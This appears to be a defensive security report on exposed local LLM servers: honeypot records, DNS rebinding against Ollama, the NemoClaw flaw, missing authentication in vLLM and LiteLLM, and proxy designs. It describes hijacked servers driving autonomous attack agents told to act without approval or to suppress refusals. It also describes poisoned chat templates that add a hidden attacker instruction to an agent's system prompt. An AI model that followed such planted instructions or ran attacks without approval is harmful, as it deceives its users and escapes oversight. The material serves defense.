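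Zenity Labs describes three operators who used its Ollama and LiteLLM decoys between March and May 2026. The first sent a 140,000-character prompt with instructions for Strix, an openly available agent for testing website security, and targeted a French auction site. Zenity blocked the attempt. The second loaded the definitions of 150 hacking tools but named no target. The third connected OpenAI's Codex coding agent with instructions written to suppress refusals, apparently for reverse-engineering websites' code, but sent only greetings and other test messages.

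In June, Sysdig observed the traffic of a longer operation on an open Ollama server. Over four sessions and about 15 hours, one person's software used the server to identify programs on a target, match them to known vulnerabilities, attempt break-ins and search captured files for passwords. Clark could reconstruct the design because the software sent its full instructions with every request. The developer added and rewrote stages during the first day, and every target was on a private practice network. The developer's intention is therefore unclear, as Clark concedes, and the tool could have a legitimate use, but using somebody else's server for it was still theft.

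The software had also sent requests naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, which an Ollama server doesn't have. Clark infers that the developer had moved an existing tool off a paid service. The move would make sense, because a tool that makes hundreds of calls for each attack would soon run up a bill or hit a usage limit there.

The most aggressive instructions appear in Symantec's research, published in October. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent for running an entire cyberattack without human intervention. A Symantec decoy received the agent's prompt during the summer. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), the prompt told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps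 and without asking for approval. The request included about 74 tool definitions. A day later, a request from another address contained a hidden script for installing mining software.

Markovic's headline overstates this evidence. The decoy recorded both requests but carried out neither, so Symantec showed what the operators wanted to do but not that they had ever done it on a real owner's server. Most of the decoy's other traffic, more than 127,000 requests in all, was again reconnaissance and attempts to use stolen keys.

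These tools may also work poorly on a typical open server. Zenity's 140,000-character prompt is roughly 35,000 tokens, more than many small installations can process at once. According to AI Productivity, some exposed servers in one researcher's European sample were running smollm2:135m, and a model with 135 million parameters can't plan a break-in. Some owners run far larger models on expensive hardware, and an attacker has good reason to look for those. The patient testing that Vectoral recorded may be part of that search.

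### How much do decoys reveal about harm to owners?

A decoy is good evidence of what strangers attempt, since nobody has a legitimate reason to send it a prompt. It shows that visitors arrive within hours and that some bring complete attack tools. But a decoy has no owner who loses work or pays a bill, and many of the commands it records never run. The number of addresses it records is also a poor estimate of the number of people, because the user in Sysdig's case appeared under four.

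The design of a decoy also affects the results. The Raspberry Pi advertised several AI products at once, along with hardware that few home users have, so it may have attracted more attention than an ordinary laptop would. Visitors who suspect a trap may leave before doing anything interesting, which would make the record understate what happens on real endpoints.

Nearly all of these studies come from companies that sell protection against the activity they describe. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* states that the company uses findings from its decoys to build its product's detection rules. That is sensible and gives no reason to doubt that the captured requests are real, but the commercial interest does affect which requests get written up. Zenity counted nearly 10,000 attack attempts and published detailed accounts of three operators. The Raspberry Pi's visitors, whose requests involved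 novels and documentation, may be more typical of people who use endpoints without permission.

There is little evidence from real owners. Rapid7's traces show that many of their servers accepted commands from strangers, but the traces don't measure the damage. In the European sample, between 8% and 12% of servers were handling requests each time the researcher checked, but those requests could have come from the owners. According to Clark, better figures are scarce partly because an owner who has left a server open by mistake usually isn't watching it, and would at most notice that the machine was busy.

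## Can a web page reach a server that listens only on localhost?

A web page can sometimes reach such a server, because the browser runs the page's untrusted scripts on the user's own machine. Listening only on the loopback address keeps out other computers, but these scripts can send requests to 127.0.0.1 like any local program. Browser rules and server checks normally limit what the scripts can do. A technique called DNS rebinding gets around the browser's main rule, and in 2026 researchers found that an Nvidia product had disabled the Ollama check that stops it.

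### What a page may send, and what it may read

An origin is the combination of a scheme (http or https), a host name and a port. `http://localhost:11434` and `http://localhost:8080` are different origins, even though both are on the same machine. Under the same-origin policy, a script can read replies only from the origin of its own page. A server can let other origins read its replies by sending cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) response headers, which the browser checks.

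The policy restricts reading more than sending. Suppose somebody who runs Ollama opens a page at `https://recipes.example`, and a script on that page contacts `http://localhost:11434`. Without any recent browser restrictions, the same-origin policy and CORS give these results:

| Request from the page | Does the browser send it? | Can the script read the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| GET, as for loading an image | Yes | Only if the server permits it |
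| POST labelled as form data or plain text | Yes | Only if the server permits it |
| POST labelled as JSON | Only if the server approves a preflight, a short request sent in advance | Only if the server permits it |
| DELETE | Only if the server approves a preflight | Only if the server permits it |

A request can do damage even if the attacker never sees the reply. MDN's *Local network access* describes a cross-site request forgery in which a page changes a home router's DNS settings to send its users to fake sites. Inference servers expect JSON, which normally triggers a preflight, but a server that ignores the declared content type also accepts JSON labelled as form data, which does not. Doussot (2024) tested Ollama for the security company NCC Group and reported in *Technical Advisory* that it accepted such requests.

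Servers can protect themselves by checking two headers that the browser sets and scripts can't change. The Host header contains the host name and port in the address the script called. The Origin header contains the origin of the page that sent the request, though browsers leave it out of some simple requests, such as those for images.

Itach and Luz (2026) report in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that Ollama accepts a request if it has no Origin header, if its origin is on a list of permitted origins, or if its Origin and Host headers match. Ollama therefore rejects a command from a page at `https://recipes.example`. It accepts a GET request of the kind a browser sends to load an image, but the page's script can't read the reply, and the GET routes that Itach and Luz list only return information.

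### How DNS rebinding works

The same-origin policy depends on the host name, not on the numerical address behind it. The owner of a domain controls which address its name leads to and can change it at any time. An attacker who owns `rebind.example` can use this to reach a visitor's Ollama server:

1. The visitor opens `http://rebind.example:11434`. The name leads to the attacker's own server, which returns a page with a script. The attacker uses port 11434 because the port is part of the origin.
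2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that `rebind.example` now leads to 127.0.0.1.
3. The script sends a request to `http://rebind.example:11434`. The browser looks up the name again and connects to 127.0.0.1, where Ollama is listening.
4. The scheme, name and port have not changed, so the browser treats Ollama's reply as coming from the page's own origin. The script can read it and can send any further command without a preflight.

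The attacker needs no access to the visitor's network. According to Doussot, rebinding can take as little as three seconds after the visitor connects.

Checking the Origin header against the Host header doesn't help, because both now contain `rebind.example:11434`. Ollama can instead check the Host header on its own, since a genuine local request has `localhost:11434` or `127.0.0.1:11434` there, while this one has the attacker's domain. The attacker can't disguise it, because the browser takes the Host header from the URL, and the attack only works if the URL contains the attacker's domain.

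A Host check stops web pages but doesn't identify the caller. Any program other than a browser can set the header to any value, so the check does nothing against a stranger who can connect to the port directly.

### Ollama's flaw in 2024

Ollama had no such check before version 0.1.29. Doussot found that a rebinding page could use its whole API on every platform Ollama supported, a flaw now listed as CVE-2024-28224. The page could chat with models, delete them, and copy files off the machine. To copy a file, Doussot had Ollama create a model that listed the file as its adapter, then upload the model to a registry Doussot controlled. Ollama did not verify that the file was an adapter and uploaded it with the model. The method worked for any file the Ollama process could read.

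Doussot points out that some servers use headless browsers to collect web pages automatically, and such a browser can load a malicious page without a person visiting it.

NCC Group reported the flaw on 8 March 2024. Ollama added a fix to its public code the same day and released it in version 0.1.29 on 14 March. Ollama later asked whether NCC Group could delay the advisory so that more users could update first. NCC Group preferred to publish on 8 April as planned, noting that anyone could already read the fix in the code.

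Doussot recommended that a server on the loopback interface accept only `localhost` and the numerical loopback addresses in the Host header, each with the right port. Some web frameworks have a similar check built in. Ruby on Rails' *Action Dispatch HostAuthorization* answers requests for unrecognised hosts with a 403 Forbidden error.

The advisory also recommends HTTPS and authentication, both of which defeat rebinding. The local server can't present a valid certificate for the attacker's domain, so the browser refuses the HTTPS connection, and the script doesn't have the key that authentication requires. Doussot warns against relying mainly on DNS filters, which discard answers that contain private addresses. A browser may bypass such a filter by sending its lookups to a different DNS service.

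### How NemoClaw switched the check off

NemoClaw is Nvidia's software for running AI agents such as OpenClaw in a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network connections an agent can use. NemoClaw has been in early preview since 16 March 2026, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*. The sandbox runs in a Docker container, and the agent's model can run outside the container, in Ollama on the same machine.

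The agent ran in a container and could not reach an Ollama server listening on the host's 127.0.0.1, so NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0. NemoClaw's installer still printed "Using Ollama on localhost:11434", which was true but omitted that other machines could also connect.

Less obviously, the change to 0.0.0.0 also disabled Ollama's Host header check, which runs only when the bind address is a loopback address. That left only the Origin check, which DNS rebinding passes. The developers presumably skip the Host check on other addresses because other machines may call the server by names that Ollama can't predict.

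| Who sends the command | Origin header | Host header | Ollama on 127.0.0.1 | Ollama on 0.0.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chat program on the same machine | None | `localhost:11434` | Accepts | Accepts |
| An ordinary web page | `https://recipes.example` | `localhost:11434` | Rejects the origin | Rejects the origin |
| A rebinding web page | `http://rebind.example:11434` | `rebind.example:11434` | Rejects the host | Accepts |

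Itach and Luz of Oasis Security disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, on 25 August 2026. In their demonstration, a web page read the Ollama version, the list of models, the machine's name and its public key, and then altered the agent's model. Luz told The Hacker News that the team had tested the full chain on macOS with Firefox. Nobody had reported a real attack by the day of the disclosure.

Doussot used DNS rebinding against an unauthenticated model server two years before SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), which quotes a security executive, Randolph Barr, calling that approach "the new part". The new development in 2026 was that another company's installer had undone the fix.

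The danger was also publicly known months before the disclosure. On 31 March, *fix(security): bind Ollama to localhost instead of 0.0.0.0* (fdzdev, 2026) proposed a change to NemoClaw's code, citing DNS rebinding as one reason. Another contributor correctly objected that containers on Linux might lose their connection to Ollama, so fdzdev revised the proposal to use loopback on macOS but keep 0.0.0.0 on Linux. That revision would have left Linux users exposed.

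### Why a changed chat template outlasts a system prompt

Itach and Luz considered saving a system prompt with the agent's model, but OpenClaw's own system prompt would override it. They changed the chat template instead, because Ollama applies it after the request has arrived:

1. The agent sends its list of messages, including a system prompt such as "You are a coding assistant."
2. Ollama converts the list into text with the template stored in the model. The altered template copies the agent's system prompt and adds a sentence from the attacker, for instance an instruction never to mention security problems.
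3. The model receives both sentences as one system prompt and can't tell which of them the agent sent.
4. Ollama returns only the answer. The agent never receives the text that the model read.

The agent can't override the added sentence, because any system prompt it sends goes through the same template. Starting a new conversation doesn't help either, since the template belongs to the model. The attacker can keep the rest of the original template, so tool calls and formatting work as before.

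The owner can check whether the template has changed by requesting the model's details from Ollama and comparing the template with a saved copy of the correct one. An attacker uses the same request to read the original template. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) recommends keeping such a copy. Itach and Luz write that the client cannot detect the change, which is true of a program that only sends chat requests.

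In the demonstration, the planted instruction only made the agent add a harmless marker to its answer. Itach and Luz list much worse possibilities, including insecure code, recommendations for malicious software packages, and leaks of files the agent has read. Whether such attacks would work depends on how reliably the model follows the planted instruction and on what the agent can access. The sandbox protects the user's machine, but not a code repository or company service that the agent has permission to use.

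Attackers can also put a poisoned template in a model file and wait for people to download it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the publisher hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of GGUF files and later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program.

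Five models is a tiny share, and the number of victims can't be read from the 2,428 downloads, despite the title, because one person may download a file several times and somebody still has to run the command. But neither a loopback address nor a Host check protects against this attack, because the owner installs the template along with the model. Comparing the file's hash with the publisher's value doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

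### Which versions of NemoClaw have the fix?

Nvidia published its security bulletin on 25 August 2026. According to eSecurity Planet, the bulletin covers only NemoClaw for Linux and lists versions 0 through 0.0.25 as affected. It also associates the fix, code change f06796ff3, with version 0.0.25. Because that version appears as both affected and fixed, eSecurity Planet advises administrators to check for the code change itself.

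Luz gave The Hacker News a different version number and included macOS. Nvidia's documentation gives a third account:

| Where Ollama runs | Nvidia's bulletin | Luz, 25 August 2026 | Nvidia's documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Fix associated with 0.0.25 | Fixed in 0.0.35 | Loopback with a protected proxy by 0.0.31 |
| macOS | Not listed | Fixed in 0.0.35 | Loopback with a protected proxy by 0.0.31 |
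| Windows, with NemoClaw in WSL | Not listed | No fix; 0.0.34 added a warning | 0.0.0.0 in 0.0.35; loopback in the current guide |

WSL (Windows Subsystem for Linux) runs Linux programs on a Windows machine. Nvidia's *Use a Local Inference Server* already described the safer arrangement in its edition for version 0.0.31, so the main change is older than Luz's figure suggests. It also predates the bulletin, although eSecurity Planet dates the patch to 25 August. By all these accounts, version 0.0.35 or later has the fix on Linux and macOS.

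The fix came later on Windows. The Nvidia guide for version 0.0.35 still set Ollama on Windows to 0.0.0.0. The current guide, Nvidia's *Set Up Ollama*, sets it to 127.0.0.1 and tells users not to change it. That guide is undated, so it doesn't show when the Windows fix arrived. NemoClaw now also sends the Windows server a request with a false Host header and uses the server only if it returns a 403 error. Owners of other inference servers can run the same test.

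Nvidia rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10, but that score is for a different attack from the one demonstrated. The scoring details in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) specify an attacker on a neighbouring network and no action by the user. That fits someone in the same office connecting directly to port 11434, not a user opening a malicious page. The details also list the effect on integrity as "none", although the attacker can rewrite the model's template, which plainly damages its integrity. Changing that effect to "high" would raise the score to 8.8 under the standard formula.

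### What browsers now block

Browser makers have begun to restrict these requests. Chrome's current system, Local Network Access, requires a website to get the user's permission before contacting the local network or the user's machine. Chrome 138 introduced it as an optional setting (Chrome for Developers, 2025). According to MichaelD's *Guidance for the local network access request for our Atlassian cloud*, it became standard around Chrome 142, and users can't turn it off from version 146 onward. Microsoft made the same restrictions standard in Edge 143.

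The browser classifies addresses as public, local (such as 192.168.0.1) or loopback. It asks the user for permission before letting a public site contact a local or loopback address, or a local site contact a loopback address. Only pages loaded over HTTPS, or another connection the browser considers secure, can request this permission. *Intent to Ship*, Chromium's announcement of the feature, states that the browser silently rejects requests from all other pages.

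That should stop the attack on NemoClaw. Ollama uses plain HTTP, so a rebinding page must also use plain HTTP to share its origin. The page comes from a public address and then sends a request to a loopback address, and the browser should reject that request without asking the user. Itach and Luz's published test used Firefox, so it doesn't show whether Chrome would have blocked the attack.

Several gaps remain:

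- **Other browsers.** The attack worked in the version of Firefox that the researchers used. MDN's *Permissions-Policy* still marks the related setting for loopback addresses as experimental and tells developers to check which browsers support it. Older browsers, and those built into automated tools, may have no restriction at all.
- **Requests within a local network.** The rules don't cover a local site that contacts another local address. A malicious page on an office network could still contact an inference server on a colleague's machine.
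- **Servers with public addresses.** Chrome treats a request from one public address to another as ordinary web traffic, so the permission doesn't protect an exposed server.
- **Users who click "Allow".** Some web applications have a good reason to contact a local model, so users will get used to the question. Once a user agrees, only the server's own checks stand between the site and the model.

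In June 2025, Chrome's restrictions did not yet cover WebSockets, WebTransport or WebRTC, three other ways a page can open a connection. MDN now lists all three as covered. At launch, Chrome let sites opt out of the HTTPS requirement for a limited time.

### Safer ways for a container to reach its host

On macOS and Windows, the simplest solution is usually to leave Ollama on 127.0.0.1. Docker Desktop runs containers in a virtual machine and lets them reach the host by the name `host.docker.internal`. Connections to that name can reach the host's loopback interface, so Ollama can stay there and keep its Host check. Nvidia's current guide uses this approach on Windows.

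On Linux, containers normally reach the host through a bridge, a private network that Docker creates between them. The bridge doesn't lead to the host's loopback interface. An owner could set Ollama to listen only on the bridge's address, which keeps other machines out. But that isn't a loopback address, so Ollama would again skip the Host check. A web page could then rebind its domain to the bridge's address, which is easy to guess because Docker's standard bridge has the same address on most machines.

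The same problem arises when Ollama itself runs in a container, even if the owner publishes its port only on the host's 127.0.0.1. Ollama has to listen on a non-loopback address inside the container, so it doesn't check the Host header. A browser on the host can still reach it through the published port, and DNS rebinding should work unless the browser blocks it.

NemoClaw's current setup on Linux avoids this. Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1:11434, and a reverse proxy on port 11435 forwards requests only if they contain a random 24-byte token. NemoClaw stores the token in a file that only the owner's account can read. The sandbox software adds the token after a request leaves the agent's container, so an attacker who takes over the agent doesn't get it. In version 0.0.35, the proxy returned the list of models without a token, but the current version requires a token for every route.

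The proxy listens on all interfaces, so other machines can connect to it, though they can't use the model without the token. Owners can add a firewall rule that admits only Docker's bridge network to port 11435. ufw checks these requests because they are addressed to the host itself, unlike traffic to a published container port.

On Linux, vLLM and llama-server can listen on a Unix domain socket instead of a port. A web page can't open the socket file, so DNS rebinding can't reach the server. Docker can make the file available inside a chosen container.

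## Does an API key protect the server, and what does a sufficient barrier look like?

An API key alone is not enough to protect the server, and some servers never check one. A sufficient barrier also controls which machines can connect, which routes they can use, and where the server can send data.

### Keys that the server never checks

Many client libraries for commercial AI services won't run without an API key, so developers who use them with a local server enter a placeholder. *Server overview and usage* uses "dummy" in its sample code for llama-server, and *llama-server*, a set of personal notes, uses "not-needed". The library sends the placeholder as the key, and a server with no key configured ignores it. An application's settings can therefore show an API key even when the server accepts requests without one.

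The API keys described in Ollama's documentation are for requests sent directly to ollama.com. Setting the `OLLAMA_API_KEY` variable does not restrict access to a local server. According to its *Auth rules*, the OpenClaw agent treats that variable as a cloud key and by default doesn't send it to local servers.

A server can also ignore a key that the operator has set. vLLM normally reads its key from the `--api-key` option or the `VLLM_API_KEY` variable. According to an automated answer on the forum of Ray, a system for spreading work across machines, Ray Serve LLM ignores the variable, and operators must add their own check.

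Operators can check whether a server enforces its API key by sending one request without a key and another with a wrong key. According to Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, a vLLM server should return a 401 error to the first and a 403 to the second. This tests only the route that receives the requests.

### What vLLM's key covers

vLLM checks the key mainly on routes that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. These include chat, embeddings and the model list. Many other routes on the same port stay open, and the developers warn operators not to rely on the key alone.

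| Open routes | What a caller can do without the key | When the routes exist |
|---|---|---|
| `/invocations` | Run the same inference as on the `/v1` routes | No condition listed |
| `/score`, `/rerank`, `/classify`, `/pooling` | Run other kinds of inference | No condition listed |
| `/pause`, `/abort_requests` | Stop generation; cancel requests in progress | The server supports text generation |
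| `/update_weights` | Change the model's weights | The server supports text generation |
| `/tokenizer_info` | Read the chat template | The operator sets `--enable-tokenizer-info-endpoint` |
| `/collective_rpc`, `/sleep`, `/server_info` | Run internal commands; suspend the server; read its configuration | The operator sets `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1` |
| `/start_profile`, `/stop_profile` | Start and stop performance recording | The operator sets `--profiler-config` |

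If an operator starts vLLM with a long random API key, the server rejects requests to `/v1/chat/completions` that lack the key, but a stranger can still send the same messages to `/invocations` and get an answer. An operator who tests only the first route could wrongly conclude that the key protects the server. vLLM includes `/invocations` for compatibility with SageMaker, Amazon's service for running models, but the route is also present on servers that don't use Amazon's services.

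The `/pause` route lets a stranger stop the service for everybody with one request. The `/update_weights` route may be harder to misuse, though it looks more dangerous. It is one of the routes for reinforcement learning, in which a training program sends new weights to a running server. vLLM's description of the equivalent gRPC function mentions "configured" weight updates, so a stranger can probably change the weights only where an operator has set up such training.

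vLLM's documentation contradicts itself about `/inference/v1/generate`, which appears both in the list of protected routes and among the ways to get around the key. The route exists only if the operator turns on certain options for large deployments, and operators who do so should test it.

Even on protected routes, the key gives ordinary users and administrators the same access. If the operator allows LoRA adapters to be changed while the server runs, anyone with the key for chatting can also load or unload them.

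Red Hat's guide to vLLM lists three routes that require the API key and two health checks that don't. A reader could easily conclude that only the health checks are open. The guide calls the key "basic protection" and recommends encryption, but encryption would not stop requests without a key from reaching `/invocations`.

Other servers have similar gaps. llama-server answers health checks without a key, which is harmless. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* describes a wider gap in OpenVINO Model Server, where the key covers only the generative routes that begin with `/v3`. The server's developers recommend a reverse proxy for encryption and user authorization.

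### Ports that the key doesn't cover

vLLM can also accept requests over gRPC, another protocol for calls between programs. The operator turns it on with `--grpc-port`, and it then uses a separate port with no authentication or encryption. A caller can generate text there, pause the server or put it to sleep. gRPC uses the same bind address as the HTTP server, so with vLLM's defaults it listens on every interface.

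When several machines run one model together, they exchange data through additional ports. vLLM uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library, for much of this traffic. PyTorch's developers left out authorization for speed. PyTorch also accepts connections from anywhere and sends messages unencrypted. Adding an API key to the HTTP server does not protect this traffic.

The problem can also affect a single machine, because vLLM sometimes uses PyTorch's communication functions there, and PyTorch may then open a port on all interfaces. That port can be open to the network even if the operator sets vLLM's bind address to 127.0.0.1. A firewall should therefore block every incoming connection except those to the intended port, and the machines that share a model should have an isolated network.

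Clusters that use Ray need the same isolation, because anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on every machine in it. vLLM also copies most of the main process's environment variables to the other machines. These would include an API key stored in `VLLM_API_KEY`, unless the operator excludes that variable.

### The dispute over built-in authentication

The dispute over Ollama's missing login began in October 2023, when users first asked how to secure the API with a key, according to LeakIX. In September 2024, Ollama's founder, who posts as jmorganca, turned down a working contribution for password logins and suggested "doing this with a proxy in front of Ollama for the time being".

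In December jmorganca said that operators have different authentication setups, so the project stays "focused on serving an http API" that operators can put behind a proxy of their choice. In January 2025 a collaborator wrote, "Other functionality is added by external projects." Ollama's security policy also says users should secure access to hosted servers themselves.

There is a reasonable case for this position. A company with its own login system needs Ollama to work with that system, which a proxy can arrange but a single shared key can't. On a laptop, the loopback address already keeps other machines out. A mandatory key would also break applications that can't send one. In *AI Chat Ollama API Key*, support staff at the software company JetBrains tell a customer that its AI Assistant doesn't yet support a key for Ollama. n8n has an optional field for one, meant for servers behind an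 authenticated proxy.

LeakIX replies that maintainers have to assume their users will make mistakes. It points to MongoDB, a database that once accepted outside connections without a password. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB's developers eventually changed the defaults. LeakIX also argues that without authentication, any stranger who can connect to Ollama can exploit any flaw researchers later find in it.

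LeakIX proposes an optional key that the owner sets in an environment variable. llama.cpp added an optional API key in December 2023 (ShadovvBeast, 2023, *Implement optional API Key Authentication for Secure Server-Client Communication*). An optional key would help some owners, but probably not those who never think about access. The Docker examples in llama.cpp's documentation set the bind address to 0.0.0.0, publish the port and use no key.

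The history of Redis and MongoDB is better evidence for changing the default. Ollama could refuse to listen beyond loopback until the owner sets a key or explicitly declines one. Laptop users would notice no difference, but people who run Ollama in containers would have an extra step, because there it has to listen on another address to work.

#### Is a missing login a vulnerability?

MITRE's public vulnerability record *CVE-2025-63389* (2025) treats Ollama's design as a flaw, describing a "critical authentication bypass" in versions up to 0.12.3 that lets remote attackers manage models. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored it 9.8 out of 10 for severity and classified it as missing authentication. That classification is more accurate than "bypass", because Ollama has no authentication check to bypass.

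Zhihuang Liu found the problem and published an advisory under the account name Cristliu. *CVE-2025-63389 Public Disclosure* (Cristliu, 2026) lists code execution among the effects, but only as a potential one. People disagree about whether the problem is a vulnerability, but the copy of the record at GCVE (2025) has no formal "disputed" tag.

Ollama's current documentation still states that the local API requires no authentication, although the version ranges published for this vulnerability imply that a later release fixes it. MITRE's record lists versions up to 0.12.3 as affected, and the advisory in GCVE's *Ollama Platform has missing authentication enabling attackers to perform model management operations* extends the range to 0.13.5. A scanner that compares only version numbers would therefore flag an old Ollama server on loopback and approve a new one that is open to the internet.

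SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-63389* describes the missing login as a design decision, probably made for convenience in local development, that becomes critical when the server is exposed. This description is a better guide for owners because it directs their attention to the network rather than the version.

### What a gateway adds and what it concentrates

A gateway such as LiteLLM, which is a proxy made for AI requests, offers controls that vLLM's single key can't. It can give each person and application a separate key with its own limits on models and spending. LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* also describes connecting the gateway to a company's login system, so that deleting an employee's account also removes their keys.

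However, the gateway then holds many secrets in one place. Its administrator can read the API keys for every commercial provider, see the prompts and replies passing through, and use any internal tools the gateway connects to. LiteLLM protects this access with a master key. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key skipped authentication and gave every caller full administrator rights.

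In February 2026 the cloud security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that 294 of them accepted `sk-1234`, the example master key in LiteLLM's setup guide. Of those, 103 still used the example key, and the other 191 had no key set and would have accepted any key.

Some of those 191 may have been decoys, which also tend to accept any key, so the true share of careless operators could be lower than one in ten. Wiz's second scan, in August, doesn't help settle this because most of the more than 85,000 gateways it found appeared to be decoys or test systems.

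LiteLLM's security policy classifies a missing master key as the operator's mistake, not a vulnerability. On 9 September, the setup guide still used `sk-1234` as the master key, with a comment below it telling operators to replace it. *Production Best Practices* instead shows a placeholder for a long random value, which is safer because nobody can mistake it for a working key.

A strong master key would not have been enough, because several flaws let users gain the same power without it. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes a missing check that let a read-only account change the gateway's settings. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows how three flaws together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server. Obsidian also showed that an attacker who controls the gateway can insert tool calls into the replies that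 coding agents receive, so the damage can spread to users' machines.

Wiz's decoys recorded attempts to exploit LiteLLM and to collect credentials from running AI systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. Wiz argues that companies should give gateways the same priority as their most sensitive systems, as Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports. That is sound advice for a gateway that holds keys to paid accounts, but a team that only uses one local model may be better off with an ordinary reverse proxy, which has fewer features to attack and no provider keys to steal.

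### How to design the proxy

A proxy protects the server only if callers can't bypass it, so the inference server should listen on an address that only the proxy can reach. *API security*, a set of personal notes, gives a Docker example in which the published port belongs to Caddy, a reverse proxy, and Ollama runs behind it.

The proxy should forward a short list of exact routes and reject everything else. A list of forbidden routes is weaker, because an update or a plugin can add a route that the list doesn't cover. Allowing everything under `/v1` is also too broad for vLLM, since it would let callers load adapters. A short list of allowed routes can also keep callers from reaching unknown flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) describes a memory flaw in six llama-server routes, including `/tokenize` and `/rerank`, none of which a chat-only proxy would forward.

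Allowing only certain routes still doesn't limit what a client can request through them. On a signed-in Ollama server, for example, a client can also use the owner's cloud models through the permitted chat route. By default, vLLM lets a client request up to 16,384 alternative answers in one chat request. For public servers, vLLM's developers suggest lowering that limit to a value such as 64 or 128 and setting rate limits at the proxy.

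Nginx and Caddy can restrict routes without a paid licence. LiteLLM can restrict routes only in its Enterprise edition, according to LiteLLM's *Control Public & Private Routes*.

### One laptop

Someone who runs Ollama or llama-server on a laptop and uses it only from programs on that laptop doesn't need a proxy.

| Control | Choice | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind address | `127.0.0.1` | Connections from other machines | Every program on the laptop |
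| Proxy and routes | None; Ollama checks the Host header itself | DNS rebinding against Ollama | Local programs that change or delete models |
| Caller identity | None for Ollama; a key for llama-server | Programs and web pages without the key | Programs that can read the key from another program's settings |
| Encryption | None; traffic stays on the laptop | Nothing | Software with administrator rights can read the traffic |
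| Outbound rules | `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1`, or `--offline` for llama-server | Ollama's cloud models; llama-server's downloads | Applications that send prompts elsewhere themselves |
| External test | Request the model list from a phone on the same Wi-Fi | An unnoticed change of bind address | Tunnels, which need a test from another network |

The bind address matters more on a laptop than on a desktop because a laptop changes networks. At home, binding to 0.0.0.0 may expose the server only to the family, but in a hotel it can expose the server to every guest whose device can reach the laptop.

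### An agent in a container

An attacker can plant instructions in the web pages and files an agent reads, so the barrier has to protect the server from the agent, even though the agent is a legitimate client. In this example, Ollama runs on the host and the agent runs in a container, with a proxy between them.

| Control | Choice | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind address | Ollama on `127.0.0.1`; on Linux, the proxy on Docker's bridge address | Connections from other machines; DNS rebinding | Other containers can connect to the proxy |
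| Proxy and routes | Chat and the model list only | A hijacked agent that tries to change, pull or delete models | Floods of chat requests, unless the proxy limits them |
| Caller identity | A random token that the sandbox adds outside the container | Callers without the token; theft of the token by the agent | The hijacked agent's own requests, which still carry the token |
| Encryption | None; traffic stays on one machine | Nothing | The host's administrator can read the traffic |
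| Outbound rules | Only the proxy and the sites the task needs | Uploads to an attacker's site; access to internal services | Uploads through a permitted site |
| External test | Requests from inside the container and from another machine | Rules that look right but don't work | Flaws in the programs themselves |

NemoClaw's sandbox handles the token this way, but it adds the token to the agent's requests even if somebody has hijacked the agent. Only the proxy's list of allowed routes prevents the agent from rewriting its own model's chat template.

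With Docker Desktop on macOS and Windows, the agent could skip the proxy and call Ollama on port 11434 through `host.docker.internal`. An outbound rule has to block that port and allow only the proxy's port.

A container doesn't restrict outgoing connections by itself. vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written Python code in a Docker container, and the developers warn that the container may be able to reach the local network and the cloud provider's internal credential service.

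To test the route list safely, the owner can send a request from inside the container to delete a model that doesn't exist. If the proxy rejects forbidden routes with a 403 error, that error shows that it blocked the request. A "model not found" error shows that the request reached Ollama. The owner should also try port 11434 directly and call the proxy from another machine without the token.

### A team server

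Suppose twenty employees share a model that vLLM serves from one machine. They connect from the office or through the company's VPN, and nobody needs access from the public internet.

| Control | Choice | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind address and firewall | vLLM on `127.0.0.1`; a firewall that admits users only to the proxy's port 443 | Requests that skip the proxy; access to gRPC and PyTorch ports | Programs on the server; flaws in the proxy |
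| Proxy and routes | `/v1/chat/completions` and `/v1/models` | `/invocations`, `/pause`, `/update_weights` and adapter changes | Expensive or malicious requests to the permitted routes |
| Caller identity | A separate key or company login for each person and application | Anonymous use; access by former employees | Stolen keys; misuse by colleagues |
| Encryption | HTTPS between users and the proxy | Reading or changing prompts on the network | The server's operator can read the prompts |
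| Outbound rules | Block all new connections except those to approved addresses | Requests to internal services; uploads by an intruder | Misuse of the approved addresses |
| External test | Requests and a port scan from other machines | Forgotten ports and faulty rules | Misuse by people with valid access |

The operator has to set the bind address explicitly, because vLLM listens on all interfaces by default. If the proxy runs on a different machine, vLLM needs an address on a private network, and the connection between them needs encryption. Operators can add a second layer by giving vLLM its own key, shared only with the proxy, but a program on the server could still use `/invocations` without that key.

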